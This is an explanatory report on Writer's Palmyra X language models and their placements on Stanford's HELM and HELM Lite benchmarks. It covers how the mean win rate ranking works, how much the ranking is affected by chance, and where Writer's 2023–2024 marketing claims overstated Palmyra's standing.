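# Writer's Palmyra X models and their rankings on Stanford's HELM benchmark

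## The Palmyra X models and Stanford's HELM leaderboards

Palmyra X is a line of large language models from Writer, a San Francisco company that sells generative AI to businesses. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text in response to prompts. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a public benchmark from Stanford University, whose staff run models from many developers through the same tests and post the results on leaderboards. Writer advertised high HELM placements for Palmyra in July 2023 and January 2024. Between those dates, Stanford launched a second, smaller benchmark, HELM Lite, and Writer released new models, so the two advertisements concern different models on different tests.

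### Writer and the Palmyra X line

May Habib, the chief executive, and Waseem AlShikh, the chief technology officer, founded Writer in mid-2020. They had previously run Qordoba, a language processing and machine translation company, and Writer began as a tool for marketing teams, according to VentureBeat. The company raised $100 million in September 2023, and its clients have included Accenture, Vanguard, HubSpot and Pinterest. Habib argued that such customers need smaller models with carefully chosen training data, because a model like GPT-4 would cost too much to run in their own environment. Writer therefore has to show that a small model is good enough, and a university's leaderboard is about the most credible place to do that.

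Writer launched its first Palmyra models in February 2023, in sizes of 128 million, 5 billion and 20 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Anyone could download these models, but Writer kept the X line closed. Writer's *Models*, a table for developers from April 2024, shows that customers could reach the X models only through Writer's platform or its API (a connection that lets other software send prompts to the model), under a commercial licence.

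The table below lists the Palmyra X models. Context length is the maximum number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that a model can process at once.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Context length | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra X | Mid-2023 | 43 billion | No figure found | Not on Writer's current list |
| Palmyra X V2 | On HELM Lite, December 2023 | 33 billion | 8,000 | Not on the list under this name |
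| Palmyra X V3 | On HELM Lite, December 2023 | 72 billion | No figure found | Not on the list under this name |
| Palmyra X 003 | March 2024 (unconfirmed) | No figure found | 32,000 | Retired 13 July 2026 |
| Palmyra X 004, now X4 | October 2024 | No figure found | 128,000 | Retires 14 December 2026 |
| Palmyra X5 | April 2025 | No figure found | 1 million | Retires 14 December 2026 |
| Palmyra X6 | August 2026 | No figure found | 1 million | Current |

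*Models*, the model list of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which built and ran HELM, gives the same sizes for the first three models. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Stanford almost certainly got the figures from Writer. Outsiders could not download the X models and count the parameters.

Later versions of Palmyra X were not always larger. X V2 was smaller than the model it followed, and X V3 was more than twice as large as X V2. Writer also had a Palmyra X 32K, with 33 billion parameters and a longer context. In the July 2023 press release, AlShikh praised "an efficient-sized model that doesn't exceed 43 billion parameters" (Writer, 2023). By the end of that year, the company's highest-ranked model had 72 billion parameters.

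Writer presented X 004, the first of three later models, as able to carry out actions inside business software. On 28 April 2025, it announced X5, which raised the context length to a million tokens (Writer, 2025). X6 followed on 13 August 2026 and was intended for marketing and revenue teams (SiliconANGLE, *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model*, 2026).

Writer announced in *List models*, a page of its developer documentation, that it would remove X 003 on 13 July 2026, and told customers to move to X5. Its list of deprecated models now includes X 003 with that same date and X5 with the date 14 December 2026, so a customer who followed the advice in July would have to move again five months later.

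### Whether X V3 and X 003 are the same model

Stanford's leaderboard listed a model called Palmyra X V3, and Writer sold a product called Palmyra X 003. The two are probably the same model, though neither organisation appears to have said so.

The model that Stanford lists as Palmyra X V3 appears to be the one Writer calls Palmyra X 003. Writer's January 2024 announcement, *HELM benchmark findings showcase Palmyra LLMs as leader in production-ready generative AI*, calls the company's HELM Lite entry simply "Palmyra", gives its size as 72 billion parameters, and reports that only two GPT-4 models scored higher overall and that no model scored higher in translation. X V3 is the only Palmyra model on Stanford's list with 72 billion parameters, and *HELM Lite*, the post by Liang, Mai and colleagues that launched the benchmark, also names it as the best model on the translation test. Writer's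 product page, *Palmyra X 003 Instruct*, claims the same results for X 003, with third place on HELM at release and first place in translation. The numbering fits as well, since Writer's list of retired models includes a Palmyra X 002, which would correspond to X V2.

Some details conflict. On the product page, the translation title came after the launch ("has since claimed"), whereas X V3 had it in the first published results. LLM Reference, an online catalogue of models, lists Palmyra X 003's release date as March 2024, about three months after HELM Lite appeared, but no announcement from Writer confirms that date. Writer's developer table from April 2024 includes X V3 and not X 003, but the company had last updated it three months earlier, so the omission proves little. If the March date is right, X 003 could be a later build of X V3 under a new name, with a longer context or further tuning,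 and the December 2023 scores would then be for a model similar but not identical to the one customers bought.

### What Writer disclosed about training

The most concrete public fact about X V3 is that it was trained on more than 3 trillion tokens of text, according to Writer's table. That was a large but not exceptional amount. Stanford's list gives 2 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model whose largest version is about the same size as X V3, and more than 15 trillion for its successor, Llama 3.

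Stanford's list also includes some of the methods. Writer first trained X V3 on raw text and then applied direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to adjust the model towards the preferred one. The model uses multiquery attention, which saves memory and speeds up text generation. According to the list, Writer trained X V2 on more than 2 trillion tokens and used FlashAttention-2, a faster way of doing the same attention calculations. Writer used human feedback to train the original Palmyra X to follow instructions, with a rule for stopping that stage early. Other developers used most of these techniques too, so the techniques do little to explain why a 72-billion-parameter model would rank near the top of a leaderboard.

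The choice of training text might explain more, but it is poorly documented. In its 2023 release, Writer described Palmyra's training data as "high-quality formal writing" and called the models transparent and auditable. Neither Writer's own table nor Stanford's list gives the datasets or computing power used to train X V3, or mentions a check for test questions in the training data. Such a check matters for the rankings because a model trained on a test question can answer it from memory.

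Another source is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which CRFM scores developers on 100 points of disclosure. For the first edition, in October 2023, its researchers searched ten companies' documents themselves. For the second, in May 2024, they asked 19 companies to write their own reports, and 14 agreed (Stanford CRFM, 2024). Writer was among the 14. The reports provided new information on an average of 17 indicators per developer, but this information was the companies' own account. The index also measures how much a developer discloses, not how well its model works.

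A newer report in the same series, Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, covers X5, which came out more than a year after the December 2023 rankings. In it, Writer describes its training data only in broad categories: public internet data, data licensed from third parties and text generated by other models. Writer also states that it does not train on customer data.

### Why Stanford built HELM

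Before HELM, language models had often not been tested on the same tasks, which made them hard to compare. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) chose 16 core tests, which they call scenarios, and checked which ones earlier work had used on each of 30 prominent models. On average, a model had results on 17.9% of them. The original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. The researchers found no public results for several commercial models, including one from Cohere and one from AI21 Labs.

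Even a shared test did not guarantee a fair comparison. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, some developers reported accuracy after training their model further for the task, while others reported accuracy from a prompt alone. One model's accuracy on one scenario could range from 30% to 80% depending on how the researcher set up the prompt. A developer that chose its own tests and prompts could therefore publish a flattering score without misreporting anything.

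To fix this, CRFM ran the models itself. It gave each model the same scenarios and the same plain prompts, which included five solved examples to show the task and the answer format. Coverage of the core scenarios rose from 17.9% to 96%. CRFM also published every prompt and answer so that outsiders could check the scores against them.

Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a model that does poorly under HELM's uniform conditions may do well under others. They also had a limited understanding of how many models had been trained on the test material. HELM was still attractive to a company of Writer's size because it provided an independent test of Writer's models under the same conditions as OpenAI's.

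### From HELM Classic to HELM Lite

The original benchmark, which CRFM released in November 2022 and now calls HELM Classic, was designed to be broad. Its 16 core scenarios covered six kinds of task, including question answering, summarization and the detection of toxic comments, all in English. The researchers tried to measure seven things on each scenario: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Robustness and fairness concern whether its answers hold up when the tester makes changes such as adding typing errors or switching the dialect. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of scenario and measure, and added 26 more scenarios aimed at particular skills and risks. The evaluation used 4,939 runs and about 12 billion tokens.

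No Palmyra model was among the first 30, but CRFM meant HELM to grow and later added Writer's models. A copy of the HELM Classic front page lists 103 models, including six from Writer: Palmyra Base, Palmyra Large, InstructPalmyra, Palmyra E, Silk Road and the 43-billion-parameter Palmyra X. A listing does not prove that Stanford ran the model on every scenario, or on any. The evidence is better for Palmyra X, because Writer's press release credited HELM for the company's scores. AIwire carried the release on 17 July as *Writer’s Generative AI Platform Breaks New Ground in HELM Benchmarking* (2023). Its full text includes figures for three question-answering scenarios, a small part of what HELM Classic measured.

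By late 2023 the benchmark had become too heavy for its makers. HELM Lite, which they launched that December, measures capabilities only. In the launch post Liang and colleagues gave a reason for most of the cuts:

- They dropped the robustness and fairness measures because, in the simple form HELM Classic used, these had tracked accuracy closely.
- They dropped calibration because many newer commercial models no longer reveal the probabilities needed to calculate it.
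- They dropped the information-retrieval scenario because it cost too much to run.
- They tested each model with one random choice of solved examples where HELM Classic had used three, and accepted that single results would be less stable.

Stanford planned a separate safety benchmark with the industry group MLCommons. A high rank on HELM Lite therefore does not indicate how biased or toxic a model's output is, which a business would want to know before offering the model to customers.

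The smaller design left room for new subjects, so HELM Lite added medical licensing questions, legal interpretation and translation into English alongside school mathematics, general knowledge and questions about stories. Writer had reason to want good results in medicine and translation, because it sold a specialist medical model and its founders had come from machine translation.

Stanford tested two Palmyra models for HELM Lite's launch, X V2 and X V3, but not the older Palmyra X that was the subject of the July 2023 release. Palmyra X was scored on HELM Classic and X V3 on HELM Lite, and no Palmyra model was scored on both, so the difference between their placements doesn't measure how much Writer's models improved in those months. X 004 was added to HELM Lite later. Run files from Stanford NLP (2024) show that it was being tested on the science, mathematics and legal scenarios on 29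 August 2024, about six weeks before its public release, which suggests that Writer had given Stanford early access.

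## How HELM Lite turned answers into a ranking

To rank models on HELM Lite, Stanford scored each model's answers on every scenario, then compared each model's scores with those of the others and counted the wins. A model's rank therefore depended partly on which other models were on the list and partly on whether it gave its answers in the form Stanford's software required.

### From a question to a score

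The first version of HELM Lite, v1.0.0, had nine scenarios but ten results, because NaturalQuestions, a set of Google search queries, came in two versions. Unlike the closed-book version, the open-book version included the relevant Wikipedia passage in the prompt. Stanford CRFM kept a separate results file for each version.

| Result | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Answer questions about books and film scripts | F1 |
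| NaturalQuestions, open-book | Answer search queries, with the passage supplied | F1 |
| NaturalQuestions, closed-book | Answer search queries, with no passage | F1 |
| OpenbookQA | Choose answers to elementary science questions | Exact match |
| MMLU | Choose answers to exam questions in five subjects | Exact match |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | Equivalent answer |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school mathematics problems | Exact match of the final number |
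| LegalBench | Do five tasks in legal interpretation | Exact match |
| MedQA | Choose answers to US medical licensing questions | Exact match |
| WMT14 | Translate from five languages into English | BLEU-4 |

The ten results carried equal weight in the ranking, so the two based on search queries made up a fifth of it. Translation from Czech, German, French, Hindi and Russian counted as one result and made up a tenth.

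Palmyra X V3's MedQA test is typical of how HELM Lite scored models. Stanford's software took at most 1,000 exam questions. It put five solved examples before each question, or fewer if five didn't fit in the prompt, and sent the text to the model, which had to continue the pattern by giving the letter of an answer. The score was the share of answers that matched the key. Writer reports a score of 0.684 for Palmyra X V3.

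On the two mathematics scenarios, the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. For GSM8K, the software checked only the last number in the response. Stanford CRFM's *Releases*, the change log for the HELM software, lists this rule in the same release as HELM Lite's settings.

Free-text answers need a less strict measure than exact match. F1 combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie", a model that answers "Marie Curie" scores 1. The answer "It was Marie Curie" scores 0.67, because it contains both reference words but only half of its own words match. A correct ten-word sentence containing the name would score 0.33. Liang and colleagues called such measures imperfect but meaningful for short answers. BLEU-4, the translation score, counts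 runs of up to four words that the model's translation shares with a reference translation, so a good translation in different words can score badly.

Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards*, a guide to rerunning the tests, shows that HELM Lite used only one random seed, or one choice of solved examples, as did HELM Classic from version 0.2.4. Anyone who can still access a model can use the guide's settings to repeat its run. X V3 is probably the retired X 003, so access to it is now doubtful. Without access, readers can check only the prompts and answers that Stanford published at the time.

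Some of the scores were lower than those the developers had reported for the same models. Liang and colleagues could not say exactly why, because developers often kept their prompts private, but they noted that some developers used more elaborate methods, such as sampling several answers and combining them. A HELM Lite score is therefore not directly comparable to one from a developer's own announcement.

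### The format rule

A base language model continues whatever text it receives. Given five questions with short answers and then a sixth question, it will usually produce a sixth short answer. An assistant model has been further trained to hold a conversation and is more likely to add an explanation or a polite opening. Stanford could test the base versions of open models such as Llama 2, but it had access only to versions of GPT-4 and Claude that behaved like assistants. Their long replies often broke the format that automatic scoring needs.

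Stanford's remedy was to wrap the prompt in fixed text. For GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, on tasks where the model had to write its own answer, the software added a note before the examples saying that some input-output examples would follow and that the last output was missing. After the examples it added, "It is critical to follow the format of the preceding outputs!" Stanford did not adapt this text to each model or scenario.

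Liang and colleagues do not list Palmyra among the models that received the wrapper. This did not necessarily put Palmyra at a disadvantage, because Stanford added the wrapper to limit a weakness of the assistant models, and Palmyra evidently kept to the format well enough without it, even though Writer had tuned X V3 on preferred answers. Still, the prompts were not identical for every model, which made the comparison slightly less uniform.

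Even with the wrapper, models sometimes lost marks for giving a correct answer in the wrong format. Liang and colleagues defended the penalty on the grounds that the prompt had told the model explicitly what to do, and that format matters when another program has to use the answer, even if it hardly matters to a person reading it. This is reasonable, but it means HELM Lite tests instruction-following as well as knowledge.

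The penalty affected the top of the table. GPT-4 Turbo, the newer model, finished below GPT-4, which Liang and colleagues attributed to GPT-4 Turbo following instructions less well. Yet it had the best score of any model on MedQA, where the answer is a single letter. One would expect this from a model that knew the material but lost marks elsewhere for the form of its answers, although the launch post does not break the losses down by scenario. Those losses helped any model that finished close to GPT-4 Turbo.

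Stanford CRFM later split HELM Lite's settings into two configurations, one of which adds instructions about output format for instruction-following models. The file names are dated 24 April 2024, four months after the launch. The two configurations use somewhat different prompts, so a later Palmyra model's result is not strictly comparable with X V3's.

### From scores to places

Each model had ten scores on scales that did not match. Palmyra's 0.262 in translation was the best of any model, for instance, but its much higher 0.938 on OpenbookQA was not the top score there. Liang and colleagues chose to rank models by mean win rate, which uses only the order of the models on each scenario. They also considered averaging the scores, which they found easy to understand but "dubious semantically", since it adds up quantities of different kinds.

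With N models, the calculation is:

- Win rate on one scenario = number of rivals the model beats ÷ (N − 1)
- Mean win rate = sum of the model's win rates ÷ number of scenarios

The launch post lists 31 models, so each was compared with 30 others. Palmyra X V3 came first in translation, so it scored 30 ÷ 30 = 1 on that scenario. The runner-up would have scored 29 ÷ 30, or 0.97, no matter how far behind it was.

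Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a mean win rate has no meaning in isolation, because it depends on the full set of models compared. A model can move up or down in the ranking when its own answers have not changed. Two models can even swap places with each other, as in the following invented example, which starts with only models A and B on three scenarios.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
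|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 60 | 0.67 |
| B | 79 | 79 | 70 | 0.33 |

A wins two scenarios out of three and leads. Now B's developer adds two weaker versions of B.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 60 | 0.67 |
| B | 79 | 79 | 70 | 0.78 |
| B, second version | 78 | 78 | 69 | 0.44 |
| B, third version | 77 | 77 | 68 | 0.11 |

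B now leads, even though neither model's scores have changed. B still loses to A on the first two scenarios, but it beats the two other versions of B, so its win rate there rises from 0 to 0.67. A's win rate on those scenarios was already 1, so it could not rise. On the third scenario, A loses to all three versions of B, so its win rate stays at 0.

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, a 2023 IBM study by Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, examined the results of 37 models on HELM Classic, which also used the mean win rate. The top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the comparison included the weaker Cohere Medium. The researchers classed the measure as a variant of the Borda count, a voting method that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. Voting theorists have long known that adding a candidate with no chance of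 winning can change the result of such a vote.

They also noted that a developer could abuse the measure by submitting many near-copies of its model, each slightly worse than the original, though they did not expect anyone to do it. Developers commonly release a model in several sizes, which has a similar effect because the sizes tend to share strengths and the largest tends to be best at everything.

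All eleven developers in the HELM Lite launch post had at least two entries, so Writer's two are not a sign of gaming. OpenAI had five, and Anthropic and Meta had four each. With 31 models on the list, adding or removing one can change the gap between two others by at most about 0.03, which could still change the order of two models that were nearly tied.

Missing results can distort the ranking too. In Perlitz and colleagues' formal definition for HELM Classic, a model's average leaves out any scenario without a score. In their example, a model has win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, for a mean of 0.6. If the last result is missing, the model's mean rises to 0.9 and it overtakes a rival with 0.8 on all three. This could have affected the older Palmyra X, which Stanford may not have run on every core scenario.

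### How firm the places were

Even with a fixed list of models, the scores contain some luck, because Stanford tested each model on a sample of possible questions. Palmyra's GSM8K score, as Writer reported it, was 0.831. For a score p on n questions, the usual estimate of the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p) ÷ n. If Stanford used the full 1,000 questions, that gives:

√(0.831 × 0.169 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.012

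A 95% range is about two standard errors either side, or roughly 0.81 to 0.85. A different set of 1,000 questions of the same kind could easily have moved Palmyra's score by a percentage point. That might have put a rival one point behind in front, but almost certainly not one ten points behind. Comparisons between models are somewhat steadier than this range suggests, because they all answered the same questions and a hard batch lowers every score. The calculation leaves out how the choice of solved examples affected scores, which can't be estimated from results with only one random seed.

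The mean win rate magnifies such small differences. On GSM8K, a model that beats a rival by one question in 1,000 gets the same full win as if it had beaten it by 300. When several models have nearly the same score, a few questions can decide several wins.

Perlitz and colleagues measured how much this kind of chance mattered on HELM Classic. They used the bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from the existing data. To test the choice of scenarios, they drew 16 at random from the 16 core scenarios, allowing repeats, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They did this 1,000 times, recalculating the ranking each time. They did the same with individual datasets and with questions.

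HELM Classic's ranking depended heavily on the choice of scenarios. A different but equally sensible set would quite likely have changed both the ranking and the winner. The choice of questions affected the overall ranking much less. A few hundred per scenario were enough to sort the models into groups of about two, and adding more did not separate them further. Even with every question included, models in adjacent places often swapped, while models two places apart seldom did.

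The researchers calculated how often the top two models would swap places. They then removed the leader and repeated the test on the next pair, five times in all, so that the result would not depend on one closely matched pair. The error rate between top pairs was 22%, falling to 14% when they treated each dataset as its own scenario instead of grouping related datasets. They concluded that, in HELM's state at the time, "discussing the top model is pointless".

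The researchers acknowledge that the bootstrap has limits. It assumes that Stanford could have chosen other, equally valid scenarios, and it can only approximate them by resampling the existing ones. Someone who cares only about the 16 tests in HELM Classic has less reason to worry about the choice of tests. But the assumption seems right for a general claim such as "the best model", which is meant to hold beyond those tests.

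The study came before HELM Lite, so its 22% figure does not apply to the new benchmark. The gaps between the leading models could have been wider on HELM Lite, which would make their order less likely to change under resampling. But Perlitz and colleagues expected the problem to be "even more severe" in smaller benchmarks, and they found that reliability fell sharply with fewer scenarios. HELM Lite had ten results, compared with 16 core scenarios in HELM Classic, and used one choice of solved examples, compared with three in the version they studied. Liang and colleagues wrote only that the combined results would "hopefully still be stable". Without a similar study of HELM Lite, a lead of one place is weak evidence that one model is better than another, and a lead of many places is much stronger evidence.

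In the launch post, Liang and colleagues also noted that HELM Lite left out some abilities, such as open-ended instruction following. They asked readers not to "over interpret these rankings (or the rankings of any benchmark!)" and added that results might vary by use case.

Stanford CRFM later dropped the mean win rate for its main leaderboard. HELM Capabilities, a successor it launched in March 2025, ranks models by their mean score, after converting the one scenario with a different scale to a range of 0 to 1. Stanford said it switched because the mean win rate depends on which models are compared and because small variations in scores can reverse the order.

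## Writer's claims of 2023 and 2024 checked against the record

The scores Writer published for Palmyra appear to be accurate, and a Stanford record confirms the most important claim, third place on HELM Lite. Writer's comparisons with other models are less reliable. In July 2023 it presented leads of one or two percentage points as clear wins, and in January 2024 it presented third place as first by leaving out the two models that had finished ahead.

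### The press release of July 2023

In the July release, Writer gave HELM Classic scores for five models on three scenarios: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), MMLU and Natural Questions. Palmyra X came first on all three. The Natural Questions scores almost certainly come from the open-book version, since the best closed-book score on HELM Lite five months later was only 0.46.

| Scenario | Palmyra X | Nearest rival | Gap | Margin of error on the gap |
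|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.6% | text-davinci-003, 88.1% | 1.5 points | ±2.8 |
| MMLU | 60.9% | ChatGPT, 59.8% | 1.1 points | ±4.4 |
| Natural Questions | 79.0% | text-davinci-003, 77.0% | 2.0 points | ±3.7 |

The margins are two standard errors of the difference between two scores p and q, where the standard error is:

√((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ n)

The margins are based on an assumed n = 1,000 questions per scenario and would be wider with fewer. For Natural Questions, which gives partial credit, the formula gives an upper limit on the margin. All three gaps are smaller than their margins, so a different set of questions could have put the rival ahead.

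The formula treats the two models' results as independent, but both answered the same questions, so the true margins of error are narrower. On BoolQ, Palmyra leads by 15 questions in 1,000. That lead would be convincing if there were fewer than about 56 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For that, text-davinci-003 would have to have made about four fifths of Palmyra's mistakes. This is possible, because most models get some of the same questions wrong, and anyone could count the overlap in Stanford's published answers. On MMLU, the lead is smaller and both models missed about 40% of the questions, so a convincing result is very unlikely. Three narrow leads are better evidence than one, but Writer chose which three scenarios to publish.

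Writer also chose which models to compare with its own. It labeled one column "Claude", but its footnote identifies the model as Anthropic-LM v4-s3, with 52 billion parameters. HELM lists that model separately from Claude v1.3 and Claude Instant, the versions customers would have known. Stanford may not have had scores for those versions by July, in which case Writer used the only Anthropic results available, but the label was still misleading.

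Writer named Microsoft among the companies whose models Palmyra had beaten, but neither of the release's two tables includes a Microsoft model. Writer probably meant TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA that HELM lists in two sizes. The claim may well be true, but Writer gave no score to support it. Both tables also omit GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

The second table compares Palmyra with two open models, Falcon-40B and LLaMA-30B, and cites Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and ran its own leaderboard. Palmyra's MMLU score in the table is 60.9%, the same as its HELM score. Two leaderboards with different methods would be unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point. *Writer AI’s Palmyra LLMs Achieve Outstanding Scores in Stanford HELM Evaluation*, a news item from the time, attributes the table's other Palmyra score, 61.6% on the TruthfulQA test, to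 HELM as well. The item is mostly a rewrite of Writer's announcement, so it is weak evidence. Still, Writer seems to have compared Palmyra's HELM scores with Hugging Face's scores for the other two models, a kind of mismatched comparison that HELM was meant to end.

Writer gave no overall rank for Palmyra X. A search found no mean win rate (the average share of rivals it beat) for the model on HELM Classic, so its overall standing there is unknown.

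### Third place on HELM Lite

The January 2024 post can be checked more thoroughly, because Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the parent body of CRFM, reproduced the top of the table that month. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), the leading mean win rates on HELM Lite v1.0.0 were:

| Place | Model | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (0613) | 0.96 |
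| 2 | GPT-4 Turbo (1106 preview) | 0.83 |
| 3 | Palmyra X V3 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Palmyra X V2 | 0.78 |
| 5 | PaLM 2 (unicorn) | 0.78 |
| 6 | Yi (34B) | 0.77 |

This record is independent of Writer, though not of Stanford, and it confirms that Palmyra X V3 came third.

With 30 rivals and ten results, each model took part in 300 comparisons. Palmyra won about 246 of them, GPT-4 Turbo about 249 and GPT-4 about 288. Palmyra was almost level with second place but far behind first, and adding or removing a single model could have reversed the order of second and third. May Habib, Writer's chief executive, described Palmyra in a LinkedIn post quoted by VentureBeat as "close second only to the GPT-4 previews that were analyzed". That is fair for GPT-4 Turbo but wrong for GPT-4 (0613), which was not a preview and finished well ahead.

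### The "in production" category

In its January post, Writer called Palmyra "the top-performing model for production use", a category HELM does not have. Writer also stated in the post that both GPT-4 models had scored higher, so a careful reader could work out that Palmyra was third, but the headline and most of the individual placings omitted the GPT-4 models.

Writer said it excluded GPT-4 (0613), the version of 13 June 2023, because it was "currently rate-limited" and would need to be distilled. A rate limit caps how much a customer can send to a model in a given time. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, usually to make it cheaper to run.

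A model with rate limits can still be in production, though the limits can be a serious obstacle for a company with heavy traffic. OpenAI had made GPT-4 generally available to developers in July 2023, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI DevDay* (2023) listed higher rate limits among the changes OpenAI announced that November. Writer did not say what limit would disqualify a model, or whether it had checked the limits on the other models in the ranking.

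Habib told VentureBeat that companies building on a GPT model would find two or three months later that their prompts no longer worked well, because OpenAI would have distilled the model to save money. Writer had made a similar argument in August 2023, citing *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a paper by researchers at Stanford and UC Berkeley. According to Writer, the paper showed that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the same questions differently after three months. That is a good reason for a business to worry about relying on a model it doesn't control, but it isn't evidence of distillation, because a developer can change a model's behaviour in many ways.

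Writer had a better case against GPT-4 Turbo, which was labelled a preview on the leaderboard. A cautious company might reasonably have waited for a stable version. But Writer went too far in adding that OpenAI "hasn't revealed its plans for production use", because OpenAI had said when it launched the preview on 6 November 2023 that it planned to release a production-ready version "in the coming weeks". Writer was still describing the model as a preview nine weeks later, so it had some grounds to doubt that timetable.

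If only GPT-4 Turbo is excluded, Palmyra comes second. First place depends on excluding GPT-4 too, and Writer's reason for that was weak.

### The seven results Writer listed and the three it left out

Writer's post gave Palmyra's scores on seven of HELM Lite's ten results. The table below compares them with the best score Stanford HAI recorded on each.

| Result | Palmyra X V3 | Writer's placing | Best model and score |
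|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 0.938 | 2nd in production | GPT-4, 0.96 |
| MMLU | 0.702 | Tied 1st in production | GPT-4, 0.74 |
| MATH | 0.723 | 1st in production | GPT-4 Turbo, 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.831 | 1st in production | GPT-4, 0.93 |
| LegalBench | 0.709 | 1st in production | GPT-4, 0.71 |
| MedQA | 0.684 | 1st in production | GPT-4 Turbo, 0.82 |
| WMT14 | 0.262 | 1st of all models | Palmyra X V3, 0.26 |
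| NarrativeQA | Not given | Not given | Yi (34B), 0.78 |
| NaturalQuestions, open-book | Not given | Not given | PaLM 2 (bison), 0.81 |
| NaturalQuestions, closed-book | Not given | Not given | Llama 2 (70B), 0.46 |

Writer said that Palmyra had excelled in "legal, medical, and mathematical reasoning". The legal result supports this, since Palmyra scored almost the same as GPT-4. But in medicine and competition mathematics it was about 14 points behind the best model, its widest gaps on the seven results. Palmyra beat the other models Writer counted, but a hospital or an engineering firm would also want to know about these gaps.

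Liang and colleagues named Yi, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 as the best models on the three results that Writer left out. Writer could not have claimed first place on any of those results, even with both GPT-4 models excluded.

Palmyra's overall total of about 246 wins gives an estimate of its average performance on those three. If Writer's category excluded only the two GPT-4 models, the placings Writer gave imply 196 to 202 wins on the other seven results. That leaves 44 to 50 wins out of a possible 90 on the three, or about half. Ties and rounding could shift the total by a few wins, but Palmyra's average finish on them must have been near the middle of the 31 models.

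All three require short free-text answers. In two of them, NarrativeQA and open-book Natural Questions, the prompt includes a passage to answer from. Those two matter most for Writer's customers, because finding an answer in a supplied document is a common business task. Natural Questions was also one of the three scenarios that Writer advertised in July, when the older Palmyra X ranked first on it. Writer called its January list "some of the key findings" and did not claim it was complete, but the selection made Palmyra look more consistent than it was.

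### The win in translation

Palmyra ranked first outright in translation, with a BLEU-4 score of 0.262. Liang and colleagues advised readers to "take that result with a grain of salt" because BLEU-4 can penalise a good translation for its wording. Habib wrote that Palmyra was first "across translation benchmarks", but HELM Lite had only one translation benchmark.

The win does not look like the result of wholesale memorisation. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately overfitted a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to benchmark data. It scored between 92.86 and 96.72 out of 100 on the translation test. Palmyra scored 26.20, the best result they listed from HELM Lite's leaderboard. A model that had memorised most of the reference translations should have scored far higher. The comparison can't rule out that Palmyra or its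 rivals had seen some of the test sentences in training.

### Whether compression lowered GPT-4's score

Writer also argued that GPT-4's results showed the drawbacks of compression, or shrinking a model to make it cheaper to run. As evidence, it said that GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU had fallen from 86.4% to 73.5%. Both figures are genuine, but they come from different tests. The 86.4% is the published score for all 57 subjects, while the 73.5% is from HELM Lite, which used only five: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. In its post, Writer wrongly described the HELM Lite test as covering "57 domains".

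A later Stanford study makes it possible to separate the causes. In May 2024, Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, reported the results of running many models on all 57 subjects with simple, standard prompts. GPT-4 (0613), the same version that HELM Lite had tested, scored 82.4%. The supposed fall of 12.9 points therefore has two parts:

- From 73.5% to 82.4% is 8.9 points. Compression cannot explain this part, because the version was the same. The main difference was the choice of subjects.
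- From 82.4% to 86.4% is 4.0 points. This is the gap between Stanford's score and the published one on the full set of subjects.

Compression could in principle account for some of the second part, but differences of this size were common. Claude 2.1 scored 5.0 points below its published figure, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.5 points below. Mistral had released that model for anyone to download, so the company could not have quietly replaced it with a compressed version. Differences in prompts may explain some of these gaps. Mai and Liang also noted that OpenAI had originally evaluated an internal version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not test.

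Writer could not have known the 82.4% figure in January 2024. But Liang and colleagues had listed the five subjects in the HELM Lite launch post three weeks earlier, which was enough to show that the two scores were not comparable. A fair comparison would have used the same five subjects for both models, on which GPT-4 scored 73.5% and Palmyra 70.2%.

### Medical models and GPT-4

VentureBeat asked Habib about an argument by Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that the best general models beat specialised models even within the specialty. According to VentureBeat, she replied that medical models had beaten GPT-4 on the HELM Lite leaderboard.

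The launch results do not support this. None of the 31 models specialised in medicine, and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score, 0.82, on MedQA, the only medical scenario. If anything, the result supports Mollick's view.

Habib may have been thinking of a different test. Writer's *Meet Palmyra Med, a powerful LLM designed for healthcare* (2023) reported that the company's medical model had scored 81.1% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, and had beaten GPT-4's base model. PubMedQA was not part of HELM Lite. Writer had also trained Palmyra Med on material from PubMedQA and MedQA, which helped prepare the model for the PubMedQA test. Developers often do this, and it is legitimate if they keep the test questions separate. VentureBeat paraphrased Habib's remark instead of quoting it, so Habib may have put it more carefully.

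### What Palmyra achieved for its size and price

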